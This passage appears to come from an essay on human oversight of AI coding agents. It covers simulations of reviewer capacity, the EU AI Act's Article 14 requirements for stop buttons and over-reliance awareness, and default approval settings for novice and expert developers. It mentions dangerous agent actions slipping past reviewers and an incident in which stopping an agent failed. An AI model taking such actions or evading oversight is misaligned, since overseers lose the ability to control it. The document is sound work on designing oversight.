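Turan's simulation gives this view some support. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending her only the best 64% of actions instead of all of them cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%. Also raising her capacity to 50 cuts it to 22%. So in the model, strengthening the reviewer matters at least as much as choosing the right number of requests. But nobody has shown how to double a real reviewer's capacity. Clearer prompts, shorter stretches of work to check, and limits on how many agents one person supervises could plausibly help.

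Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes parts of all these positions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, for instance with a stop button. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't generally require people to approve each action, but for some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

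The EU postponed these obligations in 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 would normally not cover an agent that writes a download page for invoices, but it would probably cover one that assesses people's loan applications.

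The requirement for a working stop addresses the failure in Yue's case. The requirement about over-reliance looks weaker, because awareness alone may change little. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents involving agents were, if anything, less careful with approvals. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of problems that overseers must catch, so a company could provide the information and the stop button without testing whether its overseers notice any.

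### Defaults for novices and experts

Newcomers don't yet know where an agent goes wrong, so they can learn more than veterans from having it stop often to ask for a decision. With the same settings, veterans would spend attention on requests they could have predicted. It therefore seems sensible to have the agent stop often at first and less often as the person gains experience.

A coding tool can count sessions but can't easily measure how well its user understands the work. A security engineer on her third day with an agent may be better at judging a risky change than someone with 750 sessions who has never worked on a login system. If the tool loosened its settings based only on session count, the second person would get more freedom in the area where they need help.

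Some people seem to generally give agents a lot of freedom and others little, largely regardless of the type of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The comparison is limited, because each activity mixes harmless and dangerous actions, and the remaining 70% of the variation could include measurement error as well as real adjustments that individuals make from one activity to another.

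Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, which is a reason to base the strictest defaults on the action and apply them to everyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something designers choose, and they can choose it separately for each type of action. An expert who is about to delete a production database still needs a confirmation prompt, which delays her by a few seconds.

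For reversible work, settings could depend on both kinds of knowledge:

| | New to the agent | Used to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | Reviews plans and the first few steps, then lets more run | Lets reversible work run and reviews the results |
| New to the subject | Works on an isolated copy, with plans explained and a colleague reviewing | Lets the agent run on an isolated copy, but keeps the colleague's review |

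Nobody has tested such an arrangement. Zhou and colleagues found that pauses save the most time when mistakes occur early, which gives some support to the early checks for newcomers. But they didn't compare novices with experts, even though 15% of their participants had never used an agent.

Planted test actions could in principle show when to loosen the settings, but judging one person takes too many of them. A simpler option is to let people loosen the settings themselves for reversible actions in a particular project, with each change expiring when the model is replaced or the project ends. A developer who clicked "don't ask again" in her first week would then have to decide again, with whatever she had learned since.
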